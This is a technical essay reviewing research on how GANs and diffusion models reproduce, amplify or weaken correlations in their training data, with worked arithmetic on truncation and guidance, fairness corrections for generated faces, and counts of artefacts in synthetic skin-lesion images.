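Truncation can make a majority feature more or less common, depending on how the network maps its random inputs to images. Suppose a generator draws hands whenever one of its random numbers is above −0.52, which happens 70% of the time. If the numbers must lie between −1 and 1, hands appear in 79% of the images, and between −0.5 and 0.5 they appear in all of them. If the generator instead draws hands whenever the number is more than 0.39 away from zero in either direction, the rate without truncation is again 70%, but restricting the numbers to between −0.5 and 0.5 cuts it to about 20%. The effect depends on whether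 the image at the centre of the range has hands, which is more likely, but not certain, when hands are a common feature.

Nobody seems to have measured this for hands in BigGAN. The closest experiment, in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022), concerns faces. It used StyleGAN2-ADA, which truncates slightly differently, by pulling an internal list of numbers towards its average. Annotators judged 69% of the faces in a sample of the training photographs to be white and 4% to be Black. Without truncation, the generated faces had nearly the same mix. At a truncation level of 0.5, the share of Black faces fell from 4% to 0% and the share of white faces rose. When the researchers trained a generator on a set in which 80% of the faces were Black, truncation favoured Black faces. The majority gained in both cases, as the first version of the arithmetic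 predicts.

This makes truncation a likely source of amplification in BigGAN's images too. Shane's post doesn't give the truncation setting, so truncation could have contributed to the four anglers.

Diffusion models usually have no truncation, but guidance has a related effect. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, worked out the result exactly for a simplified case, in which the pictures under a label form several clusters and the model without the label sees only one broad cloud. In this case, guidance exaggerates what is distinctive about each cluster and also gives each picture a weight proportional to

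exp(−(γ − 1)/(2γ) · d²)

where γ is the guidance strength, with 1 meaning no guidance, and d measures how far the picture's starting noise lies from zero. The weight favours the picture that grows out of zero noise, much as truncation does. However strong the guidance, the factor in front of d² never exceeds one half, so the collapse has a limit.

They tested this on a text-to-image model, FLUX-Klein-9B, using prompts that produced two outcomes about equally often, such as a subject facing left or right. They used 512 starting noises at each guidance setting. As guidance increased, the outcome that appeared in the picture generated from near-zero noise became more common, but the other didn't vanish. This corrects the simple arithmetic of squared rates, which has no such limit. They also trained class-conditional models on ImageNet and found the predicted exaggeration, but they didn't count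 how often a feature like hands appeared.

### One cue or the whole picture

A classifier can stop learning much earlier than a generator. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) explains that once a cue such as the background gives confident, correct answers for most training pictures, the error on those pictures is almost zero and training has little left to correct. The pictures where the cue fails may be few enough for the network to memorise. A generator can't rely on one cue in this way, because it has to produce the whole picture, including the fish, the hands, the jacket and the riverbank.

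A cue can be sufficient for the classifier, as Neuhaus and colleagues showed with bird feeders, without being necessary. Earlier work had concluded that a classifier detected tench by the hands holding them. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) tested this with new pictures from Google Images. The classifier recognised all 40 tench held by people and 39 of 40 tench in nets, though its accuracy dropped for tench under water. So hands weren't necessary, even though fingertips are strong evidence for this label in BagNet.

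Li and colleagues tested the generator's side of this contrast by turning diffusion models into classifiers. They add noise to a picture, have the model predict that noise under each label, and choose the label with the smallest error. On the bird pictures, where waterbirds mostly appear against water, they measured accuracy on the lowest-scoring group, where a classifier that relies on the background does badly. An ordinary classifier was right for 32.2% of that group and the diffusion model for 79.4%, so the diffusion model must have learned a good deal about the birds themselves. On tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training pictures, the ordinary classifier was right for 78.3% and the diffusion model for 90.8%.

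These results concern diffusion models, and GANs learn differently. BigGAN's headless tench also show that a model trained on whole pictures can still get parts of them wrong. But the diffusion results do undermine the common inference that a generator that draws fingers hasn't learned about the fish. It is reasonable to doubt whether a classifier that responds to fingers has learned anything about the fish, but even a generator with an excellent grasp of fish would draw fingers if most of its training pictures had them.

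### Are the fingers part of the fish?

Shane writes that the classifier "assumes the fingers are part of the fish". The same description may seem to fit BigGAN, especially when its images show fins that turn into fingers.

The images alone don't show whether a generator represents fish and hands separately. A generator that has separate features for fish and hands, and uses both in 70% of its tench images, could produce much the same images as one that has a single feature for a fish with fingers attached. It is hard to test whether a network "thinks" anything about parts of a fish, but researchers can test whether it can change the hands without changing the fish.

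BigGAN blends other things besides fins and fingers, so the blended fins may not be evidence of a single feature. Shane's images for "bicycle built for two" have floppy wheels with disconnected spokes, and some of the wheels hover. The riders are hard to separate from the bicycles. Presumably no training photograph shows a hovering wheel, so this is an architecture artefact. A network that has trouble with the boundary between a rider and a bicycle will probably also have trouble where a hand grips a fish, whatever it has learned about hands or fish.

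More direct evidence comes from Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Canonical Latent Representations in Conditional Diffusion Models*. They worked with DiT, a class-conditional diffusion model trained on ImageNet. They took a training photograph of a tench and ran the sampler backwards to get a noisy version of it, x. Then they calculated which small changes to x would alter the network's internal features most. When they changed x along such directions and denoised it again under the label "tench", the angler changed and the fish stayed almost the same. They could also remove the strongest of these directions altogether:

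x̃ = (I − VVᵀ)x

where the columns of V are the directions. Denoising x̃ gave a picture that kept the fish and had much less of the surroundings.

If DiT had only a single feature for fish and angler together, both would probably change. The published pictures are examples rather than a count of outcomes, and the method sometimes fails and leaves visible flaws. The pictures are still evidence against the idea that a generator trained on these photographs must merge fish and angler.

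For BigGAN itself, the evidence is less direct. In *BigDatasetGAN*, Li, Ling and colleagues attached a small network to BigGAN's internal features and trained it to outline the labelled object, using only about five hand-annotated generated images per category. The network could then outline objects in new BigGAN images well enough for the results to serve as training data for other networks. So few examples would probably not have been enough unless BigGAN's features already distinguished objects from their surroundings. But the finding covers ImageNet's categories overall, with no separate result for the tench. BigGAN may also make little use of this distinction where fingers meet fins, even if its features contain it.

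### Counting instead of choosing

Shane's images are a few samples from categories she picked because they were interesting. Even if she took the first four tench that came up, four anglers out of four would be weak evidence of how often the generator draws them. A generator that drew anglers half the time would produce four out of four once in 16 tries on average.

The closest thing to a systematic count for BigGAN comes from the same outlining project, *BigDatasetGAN*. Li and colleagues sampled ten random images in each of the 1,000 categories, and there were only eight categories in which the annotator couldn't identify any of them. By that standard, there are few categories whose object BigGAN never produces. That standard is lenient, because one recognisable image out of ten was enough, and the annotator had just outlined real photographs of the same category, which made the generated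 objects easier to recognise.

The outline of the labelled object enclosed about 31% of the image in both real photographs and generated images, so BigGAN didn't generally make objects smaller relative to their surroundings. But real photographs contained 1.91 examples of the object on average, while generated images contained only 1.15. Pictures with several examples were rarer among the generated images, which is consistent with BigGAN's trouble with crowds. The annotator skipped images with unrecognisable objects, so the figures for BigGAN cover only its more successful images.

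None of this gives an attribute rate for hands. Measuring one would require generating a few hundred random tench images without truncation, counting those that show hands, and doing the same count on the training photographs. This would be a small job, but nobody seems to have published such a count.

The newer evidence is not much more exact. Xu and colleagues also published random samples from DiT for the label "tench", and report that most of the images they saw contain an angler. DiT differs from BigGAN in design and training method, but both were trained on ImageNet, so the anglers very probably come from the dataset. There seem to be no comparable published samples for "microphone" or "football helmet", so it is unclear whether newer models still leave out the microphone.

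"Most" is also compatible with a model that reproduces, amplifies or slightly reduces a feature's frequency in the training data. Xu and colleagues used a guidance strength of 1.5, where 1 means no guidance. In the invented example from the first section, hands appear in 70% of the fish pictures and 10% of all pictures. With a guidance strength of 1.5, the simple arithmetic puts hands in about 91% of generated fish pictures. The real effect may be smaller, but even this modest guidance could turn a feature of most training pictures into a feature of nearly every generated image.

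## Blond hair and gender: measuring a correlation in generated faces

Nobody seems to have counted how often hands appear in BigGAN's images of tench, but Nam and colleagues measured a similar correlation in faces. They trained BigGAN on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 162,770 training images. Each photograph is annotated for attributes such as blond hair, eyeglasses and gender, which the dataset records only as male or female. The researchers gave the generator only the hair label, blond or not blond, and used the other annotations to find out what else changed with it.

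Men make up 5.72% of the blond training faces. An automatic classifier labelled 5.85% of the same photographs and 3.97% of the generated blond faces as male, a drop of about a third. The share with eyeglasses fell more steeply, from 1.85% to 0.88% by the classifier's count. The researchers repeated the experiment with "wearing lipstick" as the label, and with the birds and coloured digits from the first section. The table gives the percentage of images under each label that show a less common feature. The last column is for a correction described below.

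| Label | Less common feature | Training set, true share | Training set, classifier's count | Generated, classifier's count | Generated after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond | Men | 5.72 | 5.85 | 3.97 | 6.13 |
| Blond | Eyeglasses | 1.66 | 1.85 | 0.88 | 1.90 |
| Blond | No lipstick | 18.78 | 17.61 | 11.04 | 16.34 |
| Lipstick | Men | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Lipstick | Eyeglasses | 1.05 | 1.21 | 0.76 | 1.02 |
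| Lipstick | Hat | 1.25 | 1.87 | 1.04 | 1.53 |
| Waterbird | Land behind it | 5.03 | 8.72 | 5.52 | 6.75 |
| Landbird | Water behind it | 5.00 | 8.96 | 4.69 | 4.89 |
| Digit group | Unusual colour | 20.00 | 20.00 | 0.16 | 23.50 |

By the classifier's count, every kind of exception was rarer in the generated images than in the training data, so BigGAN amplified the correlation. Guidance can't be the cause, because BigGAN doesn't use it.

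The digits are the most extreme case. They came in two groups, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, each with its own usual colour. The colour classifier made no mistakes, so miscounting can't explain the drop to 0.16%. However, a smaller GAN generated the digits, so the gap between digits and faces may be due more to the network than to the images.

### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

The first section used the waterbirds to show why the same classifier should count both the training images and the generated ones. A short formula explains how it could turn a true share of 5.03% into 8.72%. If p is the true share, α the share of land backgrounds that the classifier recognises, and β the share of water backgrounds that it mistakes for land, its count will be about

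p̂ = α · p + β · (1 − p)

Nam and colleagues report accuracies that correspond to α = 0.910 and β = 0.053. With these values, the formula gives 4.6% from real land backgrounds and 5.0% from false alarms, for a total of 9.6%. This is slightly higher than the classifier's count, but it explains the inflated figure, because water backgrounds are so common that a small error rate on them produces as many false alarms as there are real cases.

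If the classifier makes the same kinds of mistake on generated images as on photographs, the difference between its two counts is (α − β) times the true difference. The false alarms cancel, so the comparison at least gets the direction right.

The formula also works backwards:

p = (p̂ − β) / (α − β)

*On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2023) tested this on hand-labelled generated faces, about 9,000 from each of two GANs and 2,000 from Stable Diffusion. Women made up 64.2% of the StyleGAN2 faces. A classifier that correctly identified 80.1% of women and 91.9% of men estimated the share of women at 53.2%, and the formula corrected this to 63.6%.

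Highly accurate classifiers also miscount, though by less. For one Stable Diffusion prompt, 18.6% of the faces were women. A classifier that was right about 99.8% of women and 97.5% of men classified 20.3% of the faces as women, which the formula corrected to 18.7%. Teo and colleagues point out that some published improvements in fairness are smaller than the errors they found in such counts.

Applying the formula to the waterbirds suggests that the amplification was much stronger than the raw counts indicate. With α at 0.910, a β of about 0.044 reproduces the 8.72% counted in the training set. The 5.52% counted in generated images then corresponds to a true share of 1.3%. This correction suggests that the generator lost about three-quarters of the waterbirds on land, compared with about a third in the raw counts. The estimate is rough because it depends heavily on β.

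A classifier may also be more accurate on the photographs it trained on than on other images. The lipstick figures give some reason to worry about this. At the accuracies Nam and colleagues report, the classifier should have found no lipstick on about 30% of the blond training faces, but it found none on 17.61%. The reported accuracies evidently don't apply to the training photographs, and it is unclear which error rates apply to the generated faces. Zhang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing generated images with photographs the classifier hadn't trained on.

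### Favouring the faces a classifier gets wrong

Nam and colleagues also tried to increase the share of men among the generated blond faces. Their method, fairness intervention with corrective sampling (FICS), changes how the generator is trained and then discards some of the images it produces. The basic version needs no gender labels.

The method relies on a classifier that has picked up the same correlation between blond hair and gender. The researchers trained one to tell blond from non-blond faces and applied it to generated blond faces, where it made larger errors on the men. A man whose error was at the 20th percentile among blond men was at about the 70th percentile among all blond faces. Eyeglasses showed a similar pattern, but smiling, which has no clear link with blond hair, did not. The classifier's errors can therefore help find the exceptions even if nobody has listed them.

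During training, the generator minimises its usual GAN objective plus an extra term:

λ · Σ CE(f_b(G(z, y)), y′), summed over all wrong labels y′ ≠ y

Here f_b is the biased classifier and λ is a small weight, usually 0.01. CE is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that f_b assigns to the wrong label. With only two labels, the term for a blond face is small when f_b assigns a high probability to "not blond". The generator could lower this term by darkening the hair, but the discriminator also receives the label and would penalise dark hair under "blond". Drawing a blond man lowers the term without incurring that penalty.

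The second step is rejection sampling. The program keeps each generated image with a probability proportional to

p_data(x|y) / p_gen(x|y) = D / (1 − D)

where D is the discriminator's output. The equation follows from the first section's formula for the best possible discriminator.

If the discriminator's output depended only on gender, the program would raise the share of men from 3.97% to 5.85% by keeping every image of a man and about two-thirds of the images of women. For the coloured digits, raising the share of unusual ones from 0.16% to 20% by rejection alone would mean keeping four ordinary digits for each unusual one. That would throw away more than 99% of the images, so it makes sense to change the training first.

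With both the training change and rejection, the classifier labelled 6.13% of the generated blond faces as men, against 5.85% in the training photographs. The training change alone gave 6.02% and rejection alone gave 5.02%, so the training change accounted for most of the improvement. Adding rejection to it moved the rate slightly further from the 5.85% target. The FID for blond faces fell from 1.86 to 1.78, so image quality didn't suffer.

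The method worked less well on other correlations. Among faces with lipstick, the share of men rose only from 0.28% to 0.33%, compared with the classifier's count of 0.80% in the training set. The share of landbirds over water also barely changed. The method can only help with exceptions that are difficult for the classifier to label, and it will also favour pictures that are difficult for other reasons, such as a picture of a dark-haired person wrongly annotated as blond.

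### Asking for half men

A designer might want a rate other than the one in the training data, for example as many blond men as blond women. This is closer to what the first section called an intervention, which sets the hair colour without changing the mix of people. Somebody has to choose the target, because the photographs alone don't determine it.

For this purpose Nam and colleagues used 4,000 faces with gender annotations. They trained a classifier on these and used it to guess the gender in the remaining photographs. During the generator's training, the program then draws each photograph x with a probability proportional to

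w(x) = 1 / N(y, a)

where N(y, a) is the number of training photographs with the same label y and the same known or predicted attribute a. This makes blond men appear as often as blond women. After training, one round of rejection restores the original distribution, with the help of an additional discriminator. Another round uses the predicted gender to reach the target.

The method came very close to its target of 50% men. The classifier counted 47.11% men in the generated faces and 47.15% in a reference set that was half men. With a target of 30%, the classifier counted 25.72%, compared with the 28.60% it would have counted if the method had hit the target exactly.

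Both steps were necessary here. Changing the training alone gave 18.23% men, and rejection alone gave 38.49%. The annotations also mattered. When the researchers supplied 4,000 faces with the desired mix but didn't say which were men, the share of men reached only 27.04%, against a target of 50%.

### Why guidance can amplify

In diffusion models, guidance can strengthen a correlation even if the network has learned the training distribution perfectly. By Bayes' rule,

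p(x|y) = p(x) · p(y|x) / p(y)

where p(y|x) is the probability of the label given the picture. The difference between the network's predictions with and without the label corresponds to the gradient of log p(x|y) − log p(x), which equals the gradient of log p(y|x), because p(y) doesn't depend on the picture. If the sampler adds s extra copies of this difference, it aims for the density

p_s(x|y) ∝ p(x|y) · p(y|x)^s

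With s = 0 there is no guidance. As s grows, pictures that clearly belong to the label gain weight at the expense of less clear ones. For a feature a, this means

p_s(a|y) ∝ p(a|y) · E[p(y|x)^s | a, y]

so the rate without guidance gets multiplied by an average over all the pictures that have both the label and the feature.

Suppose 70% of the fish pictures show hands and are easy to recognise, with p(y|x) = 0.95. The other 30% show no hands and are harder to recognise, with p(y|x) = 0.6. For s = 2, the weights are 0.7 · 0.95² = 0.632 and 0.3 · 0.6² = 0.108, so hands appear in about 85% of the guided images. For s = 4, they appear in about 94%. The increase was much sharper in the first section's example because it assumed that only the hands distinguished the fish pictures. Here the fish also helps to identify the label, so the hands add less.

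If the label were equally easy to identify from every picture, p(y|x)^s would be the same for all of them and would cancel out. Guidance would then leave the rate of hands at 70% at any strength. In *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) proved more generally that the ratio between two groups of pictures stays the same at every guidance strength if p(y|x) has the same distribution in both groups.

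Guidance can favour one group of pictures over another even when both have the same average p(y|x). For example, if every picture with hands has p(y|x) = 0.8, while half of the pictures without hands have 1.0 and the other half 0.6, both groups average 0.8. But the average of the squares is 0.64 for the first group and 0.68 for the second, so guidance would slightly favour pictures without hands.

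Guidance therefore favours features that make the label easy to recognise, which may not be the most common ones. For example, a hand can cover much of a fish and make it harder to recognise. If the probability of the label were 0.6 for pictures with hands and 0.95 for the others, guidance with s = 2 would reduce the share of pictures with hands from 70% to about 48%.

Roos and colleagues found a similar effect in their coloured digits, where each digit had its own usual background colour. Strong guidance amplified the colours of the digits 0 to 5, which were pure red, green, blue and similar colours. The colours of 6 to 8 became less common than they should have been, and grey, the usual colour of the 9, disappeared. Grey is roughly the average of all the other colours, and guidance pushes images away from the average of the whole dataset.

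Real samplers only approximate the density p_s. The formula describes finished pictures, but a sampler works on noisy ones and uses the probability of the label given the noisy picture. Many clean pictures could lie behind the same noisy one. The sampler in effect averages their label probabilities and then raises the average to a power, whereas p_s requires raising each probability to that power before averaging. Kim and colleagues proved that their result carries over to an actual sampler only in a simplified Gaussian case, in which the two calculations differ by a constant factor.

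### What guidance does in practice

Kim and colleagues separate the two possible sources of a shift:

total shift = (rate with guidance − rate at a reference setting) + (rate at the reference setting − target rate)

The first bracket measures the effect of guidance, and the second measures the effect of the model. For a class-conditional model, the natural choices are no guidance as the reference setting and, for detecting amplification, the rate in the training data as the target.

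They measured both parts on handwritten digits coloured red or green, with the share of red rising from 20% to 80% across the ten digits. Without guidance, the generated shares differed from the training shares by about two percentage points. Guidance widened this gap, and about two-thirds of the widening occurred between the two lowest settings they tried. A study that starts from a moderate guidance strength may therefore miss most of the effect.

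They also guided the same diffusion model with two separate classifiers instead of its own predictions. One classifier was trained on the original digits and the other on a version with the colours reversed. The two pushed the colours in opposite directions, which is strong evidence that the direction of the shift comes from the guidance rather than from the generator.

In their CelebA experiment, the share of women among faces generated for "blond hair" changed by 39.2 percentage points as the guidance setting varied from 0 to 13. The diffusion model took no label, and all information about hair colour came from a separate classifier. At a setting of 0, the classifier has no influence, so the model generates faces with any hair colour. At a setting of 1, an ideal sampler would match the blond training faces, about 94% of which are women. Amplification beyond that rate can account for at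 most about six of the 39 points. Most of the change must come from the correlation already present in the photographs, which affects the results once the classifier has any influence.

Their remedy, StayFair, follows from the proof. It trains the classifier with a penalty for any difference between the distributions of its outputs for men and for women with the same hair colour. This reduced the range from 39.2 to 12.4 points, while two standard methods for making classifiers fairer left it at around 30. For smiling, which has a weaker link with gender, the range fell from 20.6 to 3.5. The corrected classifier keeps the mix of men and women closer to that of faces in general, so the generated faces include more blond men than expected from the training set. Like the 50% target, this is closer to an intervention than to a faithful copy of the data.

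Guidance settings are easy to misread because researchers use different numbers for no guidance. It is 0 in the formula that Roos and colleagues use, but 1 when Kim and colleagues guide a model with its own predictions, so a setting of 3 in those experiments corresponds to s = 2 above.

Other results fit the idea that diffusion models change attribute rates mainly through guidance and other sampling settings. *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) reports that class-conditional diffusion models with guidance amplify bias, and uses the exaggerated images to train a deliberately biased classifier, which then helps remove the bias from another classifier. Kim and colleagues found that guidance changes the share of women in text-to-image portraits of people in various occupations, by an average of 15.9 percentage points in the FLUX.2 model.

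Without guidance, the shifts tend to be small. Zhang and colleagues found much the same pattern on CelebA as on clothing. Clear-cut attributes, including gender, blond hair and eyeglasses, shifted by 0.71 percentage points on average, and graded ones such as "young" or "wavy hair" by 3.25. Even 0.71 points would be a large shift for a group as rare as blond people with eyeglasses. Their diffusion model had no label for blond hair, so the experiment measured how common each attribute was, not how strongly blond hair and gender were correlated.

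Like guidance, the choice of sampler can also affect the correlation. Some samplers add a little fresh noise at each step before removing more. Roos and colleagues found that this strengthened the correlation in their digits, but only when the noise was added in the middle of the process. On a scale where noise falls from 80 to 0, adding noise above 40 or below 5 made almost no difference. They suggest that the background colour isn't yet settled at the highest levels and no longer changes at the lowest. In the examples they followed, one could often guess the final colour from a level of about 15, when the image was still very noisy.

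The evidence for GANs is more mixed than the figures for blond men suggest. BigGAN's larger shifts in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues agree with what Nam and colleagues found. But Teo and colleagues, using their corrected counts, found that two GANs trained on a high-resolution version of CelebA were less biased than their training data, with attributes closer to an even split. One was StyleGAN2, in which earlier studies had found amplification. Both GANs worked without labels, so this doesn't contradict the results for blond hair, but it does mean that one can't assume GANs always amplify bias.

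### Giving rare combinations more weight

Another approach is to change how much each training picture counts. If a label y and an attribute a were independent, each combination would occur with probability p(y) · p(a). The weight that turns the actual distribution into this one is

w(y, a) = p(y) · p(a) / p(y, a) = p(y) / p(y|a)

Suppose again that hands appear in 70% of the fish pictures and 10% of all pictures, and that fish make up 5% of the dataset. Then 35% of the pictures with hands are fish pictures, and each of these fish pictures gets a weight of 0.05 / 0.35 = 1/7. Of the pictures without hands, 1.67% are fish pictures, and each of these gets a weight of 3. After weighting, pictures with hands make up 0.7 · 1/7 = 10% of the fish pictures, the same as in the whole dataset. A diffusion model conditioned only on the label, and trained with these weights on its squared errors, should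 then draw hands in about 10% of its fish pictures.

Retraining a large model for every new target is expensive. Sakurai and Yamanishi propose DR-Diff, which adjusts an existing diffusion model instead. Instead of the true noise ε, the network learns to predict

ε̃ = ε̂ + η · w · (ε − ε̂)

where ε̂ is the existing model's prediction and η is a step size. This pseudo-target starts from the old prediction and moves towards the true noise, and it moves further when the combination of label and attribute is rare.

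On average, a network that learned this target perfectly would have (1 − ηw) times the old model's error, so the error shrinks as long as ηw lies between 0 and 2. Sakurai and Yamanishi set η to 1 and cap the weights at 1.9 to stay within that range. The cap could matter a great deal for a dataset like CelebA, where a blond man would need a weight of about 7 if men made up 40% of all faces. The guarantee is also little help in predicting which combinations benefit most, because a weight of 1 removes the error completely while a weight of 1.9 leaves nine-tenths of it with the sign reversed.

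The method is partly robust to mistakes. Wrong weights do no harm if the existing model is right, because ε − ε̂ then averages to zero. If the model is wrong but the weights are right, the correction still points in the right direction.

Unlike the model in the fish example, the network in DR-Diff takes the attribute as an input as well as the label, so the user decides whether to ask for hands. The weights are meant to improve the model's predictions for combinations that are rare in the training data, such as a fish without hands. They don't change how often hands appear under "fish".

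Besides assuming that every combination can occur, Sakurai and Yamanishi assume that the recorded attributes account for everything that affects both the label and the output. This second assumption is hard to meet for photographs. Someone who records hands but not boats, riverbanks or fishing jackets has left out much of what appears alongside the fish.

They tested DR-Diff on two kinds of artificial data, each time asking for combinations that were almost absent from the training set. They measured how far the results were from the true distribution, so lower scores are better. On simple clusters of points, DR-Diff's median distance was almost the same as the existing model's (0.72 against 0.73). Guidance increased the distance to 1.56 because it pulled the output towards common combinations. On a more complicated spiral shape, guidance reduced the distance from 4.79 to 4.08. DR-Diff reduced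 it to 3.66, about as well as training from scratch with weights (3.77), and needed only 40 further passes through the data. When the researchers repeated this test with random numbers in place of the weights, DR-Diff did worse than guidance, so it matters that the weights are estimated properly.

The two real datasets that Sakurai and Yamanishi used contain no images. LSAC holds records of law students, used to predict who passes the bar exam, and Jigsaw holds online comments, used to detect toxic ones. They generated additional examples with DR-Diff and trained classifiers further on them. On LSAC, the original classifier wrongly predicted a pass for 89.7% of the white students who failed and 38.5% of the non-white students who failed. This gap of 51 percentage points fell to 44 with DR-Diff, and to 31 when they instead duplicated the examples that the classifier had got wrong. On Jigsaw,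 the difference in false alarm rates between comments that mention Black people and other comments fell from 8.2 to 4.6 percentage points with DR-Diff, while duplication increased it.

Each of these results comes from a single run, and Sakurai and Yamanishi did not test extra examples from an ordinary diffusion model for comparison. This makes it hard to tell how much the correction itself contributed. They leave image generation to future work, so it is unknown whether DR-Diff would help a model generate blond men.

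## Frames and rulers in synthetic pictures of skin lesions

Automatic classifiers did the counting in the experiments on faces, but for skin lesions there is a count by hand. Dermatologists photograph moles through a dermatoscope, a magnifier with its own light that they hold against the skin, and the pictures often show other things besides the mole. *DermArtifactDB* (Gómez-Martínez, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) sorts these into seven kinds: hair, dark corners, rulers, ink, coloured patches, gel borders and gel bubbles. The gel sits between the lens and the skin. Dark corners appear because the light from the round lens falls off towards the edges.

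Some of these marks appear more often with one diagnosis than with another. Doctors presumably use a ruler when a lesion worries them. Frames depend on the instrument, so if a hospital with many cancer patients uses one kind of dermatoscope, frames could become correlated with cancer across a whole collection. Mikołajczyk, Majchrowska and Carrasco Limeros (2022), in *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images*, cite earlier work in which classifiers still did relatively well after researchers removed the lesion from the picture. They wanted to know whether GANs reproduce such correlations. This matters because pictures of skin cancer are scarce, and researchers often add generated ones to their training data.

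### A count of 6,000 images

The training set came from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), a public archive, and had 26,033 benign lesions and 4,085 malignant ones. The model was StyleGAN2-ADA, a GAN for small datasets. It randomly alters the images before they reach the discriminator, which keeps the discriminator from simply memorising them. One conditional GAN trained on all the pictures with their labels, and two separate GANs each trained on a single class without labels.

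A specialist then marked the artefacts in 1,000 benign and 1,000 malignant images from each source. The "frame" category covered black or white rings around the lesion, black rectangular edges, and vignettes, which are gradual darkenings towards the edge. On a small subsample, agreement between annotators averaged more than 0.7, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was highest for rulers and lowest for the "other" category, which includes ink, gel bubbles, dates and dust. The table gives the number of images per 1,000 that show each feature.

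| Source | Diagnosis | Normal hair | Dense hair | Short hair | Ruler | Frame | Other | No artefact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Benign | 467 | 110 | 45 | 211 | 57 | 201 | 269 |
| Real | Malignant | 444 | 50 | 51 | 287 | 251 | 402 | 141 |
| Conditional GAN | Benign | 319 | 57 | 8 | 186 | 84 | 106 | 352 |
| Conditional GAN | Malignant | 223 | 29 | 8 | 110 | 365 | 128 | 328 |
| Separate GANs | Benign | 190 | 43 | 4 | 94 | 78 | 257 | 412 |
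| Separate GANs | Malignant | 234 | 40 | 16 | 41 | 381 | 197 | 289 |

### Whether the link between frames and cancer grew stronger

Mikołajczyk and colleagues conclude that GANs amplify strong biases and weaken small ones. Frames are their main example of amplification, but the counts only partly support that claim.

Frames became more common in both classes. Among malignant images, the rate rose from 25.1% to 36.5% with the conditional GAN and 38.1% with the separate GANs, increases far too large to be due to chance. The rise among benign images, from 5.7% to about 8%, is less certain. By the first section's definitions, this is amplification for the malignant label but the reverse for the benign label, since frames are the exception among benign images and became more common.

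Frames were about as strongly associated with malignancy in the synthetic images as in the real ones. They were 4.4 times as common in malignant images as in benign ones in the real sample, 4.3 times as common in the conditional GAN's images, and 4.9 times as common in the separate GANs' images. The real sample has only 57 benign images with frames, so its ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 3.3 to 5.8, and the 4.9 is weak evidence of a change.

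Other measures do show an increase. The gap between the two rates grew from 19 percentage points in the real images to 28 and 30 in the two synthetic sets. The published correlation between frames and malignancy rose from 28.7% to 33.7% and 36.0%, although the counts in the table give 26.9% for the real images.

The measures disagree because they measure different things. Suppose someone guesses the diagnosis from the frame alone, in a set with equal numbers of benign and malignant images. When a frame is present, guessing "malignant" is right 81% of the time for real images, 81% for the conditional GAN and 83% for the separate GANs, so a frame predicts malignancy about as well in the generated images as in the real ones. But more of the generated images have frames. Guessing "malignant" for every framed image and "benign" for every other is right for 60% of the real images, 64% of the conditional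 GAN's and 65% of the separate GANs'. A classifier trained on the generated images would therefore gain a little more from relying on frames than one trained on the real images.

The case for amplification rests largely on how conspicuous the frames were. Mikołajczyk and colleagues found only faint vignettes and rectangular edges a few pixels wide in the benign generated images, but large round black frames or strong vignettes in the malignant ones. This could be a much bigger change from the real images than the counts suggest. If a tenth of the real benign frames were large, a generator that matched the data would have about a 1 in 7,000 chance of producing 84 benign frames with no large ones among them.

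But the table records only whether a frame is present, not how many frames in the real images are large or faint, so it's hard to tell how much of the contrast the GANs added and how much they copied. Later annotations have the same limit. Gómez-Martínez and colleagues labelled 20,211 real pictures and marked an artefact as present if any part of it was visible, whatever its size, so one underexposed corner gets the same label as a thick black ring.

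### Rulers change sides

In the real sample, rulers appeared in 287 malignant images and 211 benign ones. The order reversed in the generated images, with rulers in 110 malignant and 186 benign images from the conditional GAN, and in 41 malignant and 94 benign images from the separate GANs. In both cases, the correlation between rulers and malignancy went from about +9% to −11%. These differences are too large to be due to chance. The terms reproduction, amplification and attenuation don't cover this reversal. A classifier trained on the generated images would learn to associate rulers with benign lesions.

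The size of the two classes offers a partial explanation. If the annotated samples are typical, the training set held about 5,500 benign pictures with rulers and about 1,200 malignant ones. The separate GANs produced rulers at 45% of the real rate for benign lesions and 14% for malignant ones. For the conditional GAN, the figures were 88% and 38%. Both methods reproduced rulers better in the class with more examples of them. *CheXGenBench* (2025), a test of generators for chest X-rays, found a similar pattern across diagnoses. It ranked 14 labels by how common they were in the training data and by how closely the generated images resembled real ones, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.947.

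However, the number of examples can't explain the frames. By the same arithmetic, about 1,000 malignant training pictures had frames, slightly fewer than had rulers, yet frames became more common and rulers nearly disappeared. The shape of the artefact probably matters, since a frame is a large dark area always at the edge of the picture, while a ruler has fine, evenly spaced marks and can lie anywhere. The GANs almost never drew the small, partly visible rulers that are common in real pictures, and the conditional GAN sometimes put two rulers in one benign image.

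Both kinds of GAN considerably reduced normal hair, although it was the most frequent artefact in the real pictures, at 44% to 47%. This also counts against the idea that GANs strengthen whatever is common. The "other" category had the second-strongest correlation with malignancy, at 21%, but that correlation fell to 3% with the conditional GAN and −7% with the separate GANs. Of the artefacts in the table, only frames had a strong correlation that grew stronger.

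Frames and rulers appear together slightly more often than chance would predict in real pictures, but less often in generated ones, where most images with any artefact have just one.

Mikołajczyk and colleagues found none of the rarest marks (dust, paper, numbers and dates) in the generated images, and found pen markings only in benign ones. A faithful generator would have about a 2% chance of producing 4,000 images without a mark that occurs once in 1,000 pictures, so the absence of such a mark is fairly good evidence of a loss. For a mark that occurs once in 10,000, absence is very weak evidence. The share of images without any artefact rose from 21% to about 35%, so the researchers also credit GANs with a "debiasing" effect. But a generator that drops rare marks may also drop rare kinds of lesion.

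### Pasting a frame into a picture

To find out what the artefacts do to a diagnosis, the researchers used counterfactual bias insertion. They take a trained classifier f, paste an artefact b onto every test image x, and count how often the diagnosis changes:

S(b) = number of images x for which f(x with b) ≠ f(x)

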